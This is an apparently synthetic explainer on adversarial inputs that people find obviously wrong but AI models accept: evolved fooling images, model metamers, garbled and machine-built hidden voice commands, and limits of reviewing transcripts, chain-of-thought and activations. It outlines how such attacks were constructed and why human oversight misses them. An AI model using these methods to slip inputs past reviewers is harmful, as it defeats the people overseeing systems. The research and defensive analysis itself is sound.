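# When inputs a model accepts look obviously wrong to human reviewers

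## What does it mean for a model to accept an input that people find wrong?

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 38 of 40 trials, a smartphone three metres from a loudspeaker responded to a short burst of distorted noise as though its owner had said "OK Google". Paid listeners, who could replay the noise as often as they liked, understood the phrase only 22% of the time.

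AI models sometimes accept pictures, sounds, text or documents that a person would dismiss as noise, gibberish or an obvious forgery. Researchers first studied this problem in image and speech recognition, but it now also affects chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). It matters for safety because many safeguards rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. Article 14 of the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate outputs, malfunctions, unsafe states and threats to fundamental rights as things overseers are supposed to catch.

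### How a model takes in an input

An input is whatever a person or a program submits to an AI system, such as a typed question, a photograph or a web page that an agent opens. Most current systems process inputs with a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a neural network as a model made of layers of connected nodes that learns patterns by adjusting the connections between nodes. The first layer computes a set of numbers from the input, and each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, until the network produces its output. These intermediate numbers are called activations.

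Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Pictures go through a similar conversion. In the models that Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, examined, a separate network turns the image into a series of visual tokens, a further step puts these into the language model's own format, and the model then handles picture and question as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. So a reviewer and a model never work from quite the same thing. When Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the visual tokens on a test of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. (The deletion was less drastic than it sounds, since each remaining token may already carry information from other parts of the image.)

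A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to a possible answer. An image classifier typically computes a raw score *z* for each category it knows and converts these with a function called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so they compare the known categories with one another. A classifier with a thousand categories and no option for "none of these" still spreads the full 100% over those thousand when the picture is television static. This helps explain why the networks in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave some unrecognisable pictures a familiar label with 99.99% confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to candidate next tokens. Lan and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" by the difference log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), and found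 that this difference could shrink a good deal without the answer changing.

### Four ways to accept, three ways to look wrong

A model accepts an input when it treats it as valid, which doesn't imply that the model believes anything. The term covers several kinds of behaviour that experimenters measure separately. A classifier accepts an image of static when it confidently assigns it a label. A speech recogniser accepts a noise when it transcribes it as speech, which can happen without an attacker. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran 301,317 recordings without speech through OpenAI's Whisper, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. A voice assistant accepts a garbled command when it follows the sound as an instruction.

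The fourth behaviour is to act on an input as genuine, carrying on with a task as if the evidence were what it is supposed to be. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about pictures that nobody had supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Developers can train much of this away. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten smaller base models that answered from blank or wrong images in 45% to 88% of cases. Further training cut the rate to between 3% and 18% and eliminated the blank-image errors, but the models then also declined some questions about valid images.

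A result about one of these behaviours is weak evidence about another. A label does not trigger any action by itself, even at 99.99% confidence. Whisper only outputs text, and whether a stray "thank you" transcribed from silence does harm depends on how the text is used.

People also object to inputs for different reasons. An input is unrecognisable if a person cannot tell what it is meant to be, as with static. It is unnatural if a person can tell what it is but would not expect to encounter it in that form. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, for example, a solid black shape covers the object that the question is about. An input is implausible if it looks ordinary but is wrong for its context, like a good chest X-ray filed under the wrong patient or a well-made forged invoice. Anyone can spot static at a glance, but a reviewer who sees only the misfiled X-ray, without knowing the case,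 has no reason to question it.

All three are judged against human judgement, which is imperfect. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), by the researcher who coined the term "adversarial examples", defines them by departure from correct behaviour rather than from human judgement, because people also make mistakes and fall for illusions. Human judgements also depend on how experimenters question people. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) showed that listeners who cannot write down a garbled message may still understand part of it, so "unrecognisable" can mean only "hard to transcribe".

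### Fooling inputs, perturbed inputs and a formal statement

An adversarial input is any input designed to make a model err. Lepori and Firestone divide these inputs into two types. A fooling input is meaningless to people, but a model confidently assigns it to a familiar category, such as labeling static "dog". A perturbed input is an ordinary input changed slightly so that the model misreads it while people still read it correctly. For example, a model can label an orange a missile, or a phone can mistake music for "Call 911 now", though people still see an orange and hear music.

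Carlini and colleagues put the attacker's problem in one line:

find *x* ∈ *A* such that *f*(*x*) = *y*

Here *f* is the speech recognition system, *y* is the text of the command that the attacker wants, and *A* is the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. The same statement covers other inputs, such as a picture of static or a string of gibberish that a chatbot follows, if *f* is any model, *y* is any label, instruction or verdict, and *A* is any set of inputs defined by how people respond to them. Experiments measure both conditions as rates. The garbled "OK Google" worked on the phones 95% of the time, and listeners understood it in about a fifth of their attempts, so whether it belongs in *A* depends on how many listeners can understand a sound before the experimenter excludes it.

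For perturbed inputs, *A* has to contain inputs that people read just as they read some ordinary starting point *x*₀. Since no formula for human reading exists, researchers usually substitute a numerical distance and search for the most damaging change δ below a size limit ε:

δ* = argmax *L*(*x*₀ + δ, *y*₀), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

*L* measures the model's error against the correct label *y*₀. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that distances based on pixel differences match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel produces a large distance, even though people barely notice the change.

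Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define *A* by the constraints on the attacker, and they describe five cases. In the first, the attacker must make a change that nobody can detect. In the second, the change must keep the content intact, as when pirates crop a boxing match that their viewers still want to watch. The third allows any input that a person would take for real, and the fourth allows any input that carries the required content, such as a spammer's advertisement. The fifth has no restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real-world attack that required an undetectable change, although most research on defences assumed something close to it. Carlini's set doesn't fit neatly into these cases, because a garbled command hides its meaning but not its presence. Gilmer and colleagues say that whether a brief unintelligible noise arouses more suspicion than a nearly perfect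 copy of a normal recording depends on where the device is.

The two types of input, perturbed and fooling, also point to opposite faults. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes excessive sensitivity from excessive invariance. A model is too sensitive when a change irrelevant to the task alters its answer. It is too invariant when it gives a changed input *x** the same answer as the original *x*, so that *f*(*x**) = *f*(*x*), although a human-like judge would label them differently. Perturbed inputs exploit excessive sensitivity. Fooling inputs look more like a case of excessive invariance, because the model still answers "dog" when everything a person would use to recognise a dog has gone.

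### When looking at the input helps

The phone experiment happens to supply an example for each combination of human and machine response.

| | The model accepts it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **People find it normal** | Plain "OK Google": the phones got it right in 36 of 40 trials | Plain "turn on airplane mode": the phones missed it in 10 of 40 trials |
| **People find it odd** | Garbled "OK Google": the phones got it right in 38 of 40 trials | Garbled "turn on airplane mode": the phones missed it in 22 of 40 trials |

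We can only find out which cell an input belongs in by testing it. Carlini and colleagues judged their garbled "call 911" unintelligible, but listeners understood it 94% of the time, more often than the plain version. The phones recognized it only 40% of the time. The column also depends on the model. Lan and colleagues gave several models pictures with heavy noise added and an explicit "unknown" option. Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, chose "unknown" for 81% of them, while the smaller Qwen3-8B never did. Yet Qwen3-32B never chose "unknown" when there was no picture, so a model that rejects one kind of odd input may accept another.

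Inspecting inputs can prevent an error only in the lower left cell, where people find the input odd and the model accepts it. In the lower right, the model has already rejected the input. In the upper right, the user notices that nothing happened, but the command itself sounds fine. The upper left holds nearly all legitimate traffic, along with perturbed inputs that the model accepts as something other than what people see. A reviewer would not catch these, since the perturbed image of the orange still looks like an orange.

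Even in the lower left cell, someone has to be looking to catch the input. Gilmer and colleagues imagine banned visitors trying to get past a face-recognition camera. The visitors can wear anything that defeats the software unless guards patrol the entrance, in which case the disguise must also pass for a real, uncovered face. People must also notice the problem in time to act. Carlini and colleagues note that a phone that beeps whenever it receives a command protects its owner only if the owner is present and can still undo the action. Ditz and colleagues draw on earlier work to give the general conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of what their interventions do, the power to intervene, control over their own actions (which a tired or threatened person may lack), and the right intentions.

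### What reviewers can inspect

Reviewers can tell directly from the input that a photograph is blank or that a recording contains no speech, but not how the model interpreted it. The output may not reveal the problem with the input either. About a quarter of the texts that Whisper produced from non-speech sounds were "thank you", and someone reading only those words would have no reason to suspect that no one had spoken.

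A transcript is the written record of what a model received, wrote and did, and it may include the model's step-by-step reasoning. It lets a reviewer follow a long task without replaying it. But the record of a picture is often just the model's description of it. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in reasoning about real pictures and in reasoning about pictures that did not exist, so a reviewer would have had to check the input itself to tell that the image was missing.

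The reasoning may also be absent. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, OpenAI shows callers summaries instead of its models' raw reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. Where the reasoning is available, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes its legibility (whether a person can follow it), its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required) and its faithfulness (how far it reflects what actually produced the answer). Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that none of this guarantees that a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for.

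A model's activations can hold information that doesn't appear in its output. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. Sixteen models mostly answered anyway. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations of open models could tell answerable clips from unanswerable ones. In the best case, it ranked a random clip of each kind correctly 91% of the time. Activations might likewise reveal evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

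Activations can also fail to show what is obvious from the input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created "model metamers" by adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. When they matched a late stage, many of the pictures still looked like noise and people's recognition of them fell almost to chance, but the network classified them as it did the originals. The activations at every later stage matched too. A reviewer reading only the activations from the matched stage onwards would therefore take the input for an ordinary picture, even when it looked like noise to people.

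## Why do image models confidently label pictures that look like noise?

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues used a computer to evolve pictures that neural networks labelled with near certainty but that looked like static or abstract patterns to people. They had hoped to produce pictures that both people and the networks would recognise.

### How to breed a fooling image

The experiments used two well-known classifiers. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, had been trained on 60,000 images from the MNIST collection and misread fewer than 1% of new ones. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, had been trained on 1.3 million pictures from the ImageNet collection.

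The breeding program kept one champion per category, the picture that had so far drawn the network's highest confidence for that category. In each round the program picked a champion at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through the network. The new picture replaced the champion of any category for which it drew higher confidence. Nothing in this procedure favoured pictures that looked like anything to a person. In one version the program altered individual pixels, starting from random static. In another it altered a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position. Such formulas tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

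LeNet gave 99.99% confidence to unrecognisable "digits", both static and patterned, within 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 categories was only 21.59%. Static reached at least 99% in 45 categories, so the famous examples of static labelled as an animal are real, but they were exceptions for AlexNet. Patterned pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same confidence AlexNet gave to natural photographs.

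A third method, gradient ascent, requires access to the network's internals. It calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the confidence in a chosen category, shifts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. This also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

The patterned pictures offer some clues about what the networks were responding to. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Once told the label, a person can often see where it came from. Many pictures also repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have become less confident when the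 buttons kept repeating.

Some of these clues were common to several networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values agreed on the label for 64% of the pictures bred on one of them, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. AlexNet also gave the intended label to 21% of the pictures bred on GoogLeNet, a network with a different design. When the confidence of three different networks was averaged, breeding still found pictures with at least 90% average confidence for 231 categories.

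Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct these mistakes by retraining the networks with an added "fooling images" category, then bred new pictures against the retrained versions. They did this 15 times with LeNet, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the new pictures still reached 99.99% confidence. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also misclassified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures as fooling images. People had bred those pictures with the same kind of formula. The network had learned to spot the picture generator's style, which helps against that generator but is little evidence that it would reject other kinds of meaningless picture.

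### Why the confidence is so high

Softmax only partly explains the confident labels. It distributes all of a classifier's probability among its categories, even when the picture is noise, but a network could also give each of 1,000 categories 0.1%.

The rest of the explanation is that training adjusts a classifier to give the right labels to its examples, which requires only features that separate the categories. If starfish are the only orange things on a blue background in those examples, the network can label them correctly without learning how many arms a starfish has. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by contrasting discriminative models, which learn *p*(*y*|*X*), the probability of a label *y* given a picture *X*, with generative models of the full data, which also capture *p*(*X*), the probability of the picture itself. A discriminative model divides up the entire space of possible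 pictures, including the vast parts that contain no training examples. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so a picture can lie deep inside that region without resembling any of those photographs.

Confidence tends to rise further into such a region. Suppose that a feature of strength *x* gives two categories the scores 2*x* and *x*. Softmax then gives the first category a probability of

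*p* = exp(2*x*) / (exp(2*x*) + exp(*x*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Suppose a network computes a value *x* from a picture and gives two labels scores of 2*x* and *x*. Softmax gives the first label a probability of 73% at *x* = 1 and 99.995% at *x* = 10. The ratio of the scores is the same, but softmax depends on their difference, which grows from 1 to 10. If every training picture had a value near 1, training never tested the network's answer at 10.

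### A theorem about confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something like this happens in a very common type of network. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, *t*) between layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region the scores are straight-line functions of the input,

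*f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*

where each row of *V* contains the slopes for one category. The theorem assumes that *V* never has two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input *x* and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a category *k* such that

*p*ₖ(α*x*) ≥ 1 − ε, and *p*ₖ(α*x*) → 1 as α → ∞

Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex (it has no dents), an input that keeps growing in one direction must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. The top category's lead grows without limit unless two categories tie for the fastest rate, which is the exception behind the word "almost".

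One standard correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a fixed number before applying softmax. This can't help here because a margin that grows without limit still does so after the division. Hein and colleagues say that adding an option to reject doesn't help either. But they also show that some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't behave this way. In these networks, each score depends on how close the input is to stored training examples, whose influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, the confidence in each of *K* categories therefore approaches 1/*K*, the lowest value the top category can have.

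The theorem does not directly apply to pictures, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until networks reached 99.9% confidence, then cut any out-of-range values back to the permitted range. For ordinary networks trained on four image collections, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures.

They also tried to fix the problem through training. In one method, half of each training batch was smoothed noise, and the network was trained to spread its confidence evenly across the categories for those pictures. The second method first altered each noise picture to raise the network's confidence as far as possible, then trained the network to be less confident on the altered picture. The table gives the average top confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories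 such as frogs, ships and trucks. The lowest possible top confidence is 10%, because there are ten categories.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in other categories | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
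| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training on plain noise worked perfectly on plain noise but failed when someone searched nearby for inputs the network still labeled confidently. Retraining LeNet on fooling images had failed in much the same way. Training against the worst case held up far better and didn't make the network less accurate on real photographs. But it didn't help with CIFAR-100, whose pictures look like normal photographs but show things outside the network's categories. The theorem also still applied, since the network reached 99.9% confidence on noise when the brightness limit was removed, although the typical factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

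### Can a model check whether a picture is probable?

Nguyen and colleagues suggested another remedy, but the generative models of 2014 were too weak to test it. A model that could estimate *p*(*X*), the probability of the image itself, could lower its confidence in a label whenever the image was improbable, and static should be very improbable as a photograph.

Tests on better generative models soon revealed a problem with the idea. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then measured how probable it rated photographs of house numbers. They report the result in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 values in a picture, so lower means more probable. New CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.46 and house numbers scored 2.39, a gap of about 3,300 bits per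 picture in favour of a collection that Glow had never encountered. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing, and two other designs of generative model behaved the same way. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more probable than house numbers.

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that the check tested for the wrong property. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the most probable single point may be nothing like a normal example. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on a uniformly grey picture, where each of *d* pixel values varies independently with standard deviation σ, the grey picture has the highest density. But nearly every picture drawn from the distribution lies about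 σ√*d* from it, because there are vastly more pictures at that distance than near the centre. With *d* = 3,072, that is about 55 standard deviations, and none of the samples looks uniformly grey. Similarly, the clothing model gave its highest density to an all-black picture, which it never generated.

They therefore proposed a test for typicality. Let *H* be the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training pictures. A batch of *M* new pictures passes if

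| (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H* | ≤ ε

The threshold ε comes from repeating the calculation on real pictures held back from training. Unlike the earlier idea, this test can reject a batch for being too probable as well as too improbable. It caught several cases that the simple check had missed. However, it compares only one average, so unfamiliar pictures can pass if their values fall within the normal range. Its success on the same two collections of pictures also varied drastically between generative models.

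Typicality may not be the full explanation either. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that another team considered it and judged it not to be crucial. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether inaccurate probability estimates are at fault instead. According to the paper, some models of another type, called energy-based models, do rate the unfamiliar pictures as less probable, but in its experiments these models' estimates were inaccurate far from the training data. Such a model might therefore give an odd picture a low probability without having estimated that probability accurately. Estimates of *p*(*X*) are useful evidence about an odd picture, but so far they are not dependable enough to decide which pictures a model should accept.

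### Does the oddness survive inside the network?

A fooling image only has to produce the intended label. The network's earlier layers might still contain plenty of evidence that the picture is not a starfish, which is lost when the network chooses a label. Feather and colleagues used model metamers to test a much stricter match than a shared label.

To turn white noise into a metamer, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the noise to minimise the relative difference ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖, where *a* is the natural example's activations at the chosen stage and *a*′ is the adjusted noise's. They kept a result only if the network gave it the same label as the original and, on three separate measures, its activations matched the original's much better than those of random pairs of natural examples matched each other.

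The experiment is based on the idea that a network discards information as it processes an input, and later stages cannot recover it. This is useful when the information doesn't matter, such as the lighting of a chair or the pitch of a voice. If a network discards only what people also ignore when they recognise things, people should be able to recognise its metamers.

In each picture experiment, about 20 people looked briefly at images and chose one of 16 categories for each, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first experiment covered five standard networks, and the second covered five more trained on larger datasets. For speech, 20 people listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle of each from a list of 793, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The clips came from two networks trained to recognise words.

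Metamers from early stages closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell gradually to near chance over the later stages, in hearing as well as in vision. Participants' wrong answers at the late stages had no detectable pattern, so people do not seem to have been perceiving a distorted version of the right category. The network's activations had therefore stopped reflecting the oddness of these inputs well before it produced a label.

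Feather and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The matches were good and their remaining variation did not predict what people recognised, so poor matching was not the cause. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled pictures to rely less on texture and more on shape.

Adversarial training, in which the network is trained on small perturbations chosen to make it fail, made metamers significantly more recognisable to people in every vision model tested. Random perturbations of the same size gave no such benefit. For hearing, perturbing the network's internal map of sound frequencies over time worked better than perturbing the raw recording. It also helped to filter out fine detail before the network shrinks its internal image, which avoids false patterns like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. But in every case, late-stage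 metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures and sounds.

Resistance to attack was a poor guide to whether people could recognise a network's metamers. Feather and colleagues compared the filtered network with one whose first layer imitated the visual cortex. Both withstood perturbed inputs about equally well and resisted fooling images better than the standard version, but people recognised the filtered network's metamers far more often. Making a model harder to fool therefore does not necessarily make it rely on the things that people rely on.

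### Quirks of individual networks

Much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, rather than something any system must ignore to recognise objects. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the others of its kind. Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised too. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks, because it made metamers easier for both other networks and people to recognise.

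Individual people could also have quirks that others don't share. Nobody can check this by making metamers for one person's brain, because the method requires complete access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design removed many of the networks' quirks, so a recognition system does not need to have them.

If the quirks are specific to each network, then matching several networks at once should cancel some of them out. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, adjusting each picture for a few steps on each network in rotation. On average, other models recognised about 42% of the late-stage results, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The gain was clear for convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring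 patches. Transformers, which can relate all parts of a picture to one another, did worse. Those with adversarial training even produced natural-looking pictures that other models often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition only with other models, so they rely on the link that Feather's team had found between recognition by models and by people.

The problem extends beyond pictures and sounds. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made metamers for networks that process items and the links between them. They also give a simple way to count how much freedom a metamer has. If an item is described by *d* numbers, and small changes to these can move the network's response in only *r* independent directions, then the description can change in *d* − *r* independent directions while the response stays practically the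 same. ReLU adds to these directions because it turns every negative value into zero. Xu and colleagues found extreme invariance in several standard designs, and changes to design and training only partly reduced it. They used numerical similarity in place of human judgement because people have no ready impression of such data.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured how sensitive people are to image alterations determined by a network with adversarial training. Eight participants saw an original picture and an altered one, then a third picture identical to one of the two, and had to say which it matched. The program made the alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, to find the point where people just begin to notice a difference. Participants were less sensitive to alterations based on the network's early stage than to those based on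 its later stages, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as a worse match between people and the network in early processing.

This result is compatible with the earlier finding that the mismatch grows towards the end of a network, because the two experiments measured different things. Feather's participants named what they saw, and the networks had discarded information that people need to do that. Kamao's participants looked for any difference between pictures, and the network's early stage responded to changes that they missed. A network can therefore be too sensitive to changes at its first stages and still become too invariant by its last. Kamao's result is more tentative, since it comes from eight people, one network and pictures shown away from the centre of vision.

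### What current models still get wrong

Most of these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A chatbot that accepts pictures doesn't have to choose a category, because it can say that it can't tell what a picture shows. Chatbots vary in whether they do this. For example, the two Qwen models responded differently when they were given noisy pictures and the option to answer "unknown".

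In *When Images Fool AI Models* (Communications of the ACM, October 2025), Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University says that in five years there had been no significant breakthrough against deliberate attacks with adversarial pictures. Robey mentions two possible reasons, that discriminative models are sensitive to noise and that a chatbot has to handle so many different uses safely.

The best models now make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but those mistakes are often strange. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently,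 across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Since Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. One possible reason is that models permanently lose some visual information when they convert a picture into activations, which is also what makes metamers possible. If a model loses the steam above a mug at this step, later reasoning can't recover it.

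## How can a sound people hear as noise work as a spoken command?

Speech recognisers discard most of the sound they receive, and in many, engineers chose what to discard before training. An attacker can change the discarded parts without affecting the transcription. If people need those parts to understand speech, the altered recording can sound like noise to them and still work as a command.

### What a recogniser keeps of a sound

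Carlini and colleagues describe how speech recognition typically worked in 2016. The system first removes very quiet stretches and frequencies outside the range of the human voice. It then cuts the recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few numbers called features. A model matches the sequence of features to speech sounds and words, and a last step uses grammar and context to rank the possible texts. In CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, a frame of 410 sound samples becomes 13 numbers. Sphinx then adds 26 more that describe how those 13 are changing.

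Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, explain what this reduction loses. A calculation called the Fourier transform describes each frame as a mixture of pure tones. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe each tone, and together they give its strength and its phase (the point in its cycle at which it starts). The usual method keeps only the strength:

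strength = √(*a*² + *b*²)

A tone with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 and a tone with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0 both have a strength of 5, so their features are the same. Later steps lose more detail by merging neighbouring frequencies and compressing differences in loudness. Many different sounds therefore have nearly the same features, and some of them are much harder for people to understand than others.

People find speech hard to follow when the sound wave is broken up, and they tend to hear it as noise. Breaking up the wave while roughly preserving the strength of each frequency therefore hinders a listener more than it hinders the recogniser. The auditory metamers that Feather and colleagues made depend on a similar loss of information, but inside trained networks.

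### Garbled recordings

*Cocaine Noodles*, a 2015 paper by Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, showed that sounds people struggle to understand could work as spoken commands. Carlini and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, then used the same program for their first attack. The program converted a spoken command into features, then turned these back into sound with added noise. This removed much of the original sound that the features had not captured. The researchers adjusted the result until the recogniser still accepted it but, in their judgement, people would not understand it.

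The researchers played the commands to an iPhone and a Samsung phone over background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The attack failed beyond 3.5 metres because the phones no longer detected any speech. The listeners worked online, knew that the clips might be distorted and earned a bonus for each correct transcription. Nobody heard both versions of the same command. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning, without knowing which version the listener had heard.

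| Command | Phones, plain | Phones, garbled | Listeners, plain | Listeners, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as intended. Garbling "turn on airplane mode" made it harder for the phones as well as for people to recognise, although an attacker who can repeat a command may accept the phones' 45% recognition rate. The attack backfired with "call 911", which listeners could still understand. Carlini and colleagues say they misjudged this clip because it is hard to assess a sound when you already know what it says. That may not be the whole explanation, since knowing the words usually makes a garbled phrase easier to understand. They also suggest that "call 911" is so familiar to Americans that the listeners were ready to recognise it. An attacker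 could avoid the mistake by testing each clip on several groups of strangers.

### Commands built from the recogniser's own model

The second attack needed complete knowledge of the recogniser, Sphinx. Carlini and colleagues started from the speech sounds in the target phrase, instead of degrading a recording, and searched for any audio that Sphinx would match to that sequence. They also made each speech sound much shorter than a person would. This hardly affects Sphinx, but people rely on the length of sounds to understand speech. The results resembled white noise.

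At first these commands worked only as audio files, because a loudspeaker can't reproduce every detail of such a signal. The researchers had to play each piece, record it and correct the difference many times. Producing "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours. Sphinx recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays, with the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker and almost no background noise.

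Listeners did far worse with these clips than with the garbled recordings. Of 377 transcriptions, one had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for ordinary speech. Three quarters of the transcriptions contained no correct words. In a further test, Carlini and colleagues placed a clip between two phrases spoken by a person. Participants transcribed the spoken phrases with 80% accuracy, but only 24% of them tried to transcribe the clip. The researchers conclude that most people did not think it was speech. But someone who heard unclear speech and gave up would also have left the clip untranscribed. Lepori and Firestone later retested these clips with forced-choice tasks, which can detect partial understanding.

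Commands that people can't understand can still sound like speech. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports a test in which 17 people listened to twelve nonsensical clips that the assistant had accepted as commands. Three people recognised "turn on light", and nobody recognised any other command. Eight found no meaning in any clip. Some of the rest heard unrelated phrases, such as "hands off the yacht", and one person wrote down French words. These listeners could tell that something was being said but had no reason to suspect a command.

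### What each defence assumes

The simplest defence Carlini and colleagues examined is to have the phone beep, vibrate or flash whenever it accepts a command. This works only if the owner is present, keeps paying attention to the alerts and can still undo the action, and earlier research has found that people often ignore security warnings. However, an attacker can't easily hide the beep. Cancelling it with an opposite sound wave proved nearly impossible even in a simplified model that favoured the attacker, and a noise loud enough to cover it might startle people.

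A phone could also ask for confirmation that only a person should be able to give. A fixed reply doesn't work because the attacker can garble that too, so the researchers considered audio CAPTCHAs, which are distorted recordings of digits or letters that people are supposed to understand better than machines do. But Google's speech recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of 50 challenges from Google's own reCaptcha and more than half of 50 from a competitor.

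Another option is to accept commands only in the owner's voice, which assumes that an attacker can't obtain or imitate it. Abdullah and colleagues later distorted recordings of people whose voices two Microsoft services had learned to recognise. Both services still attributed the distorted clips to the right speakers.

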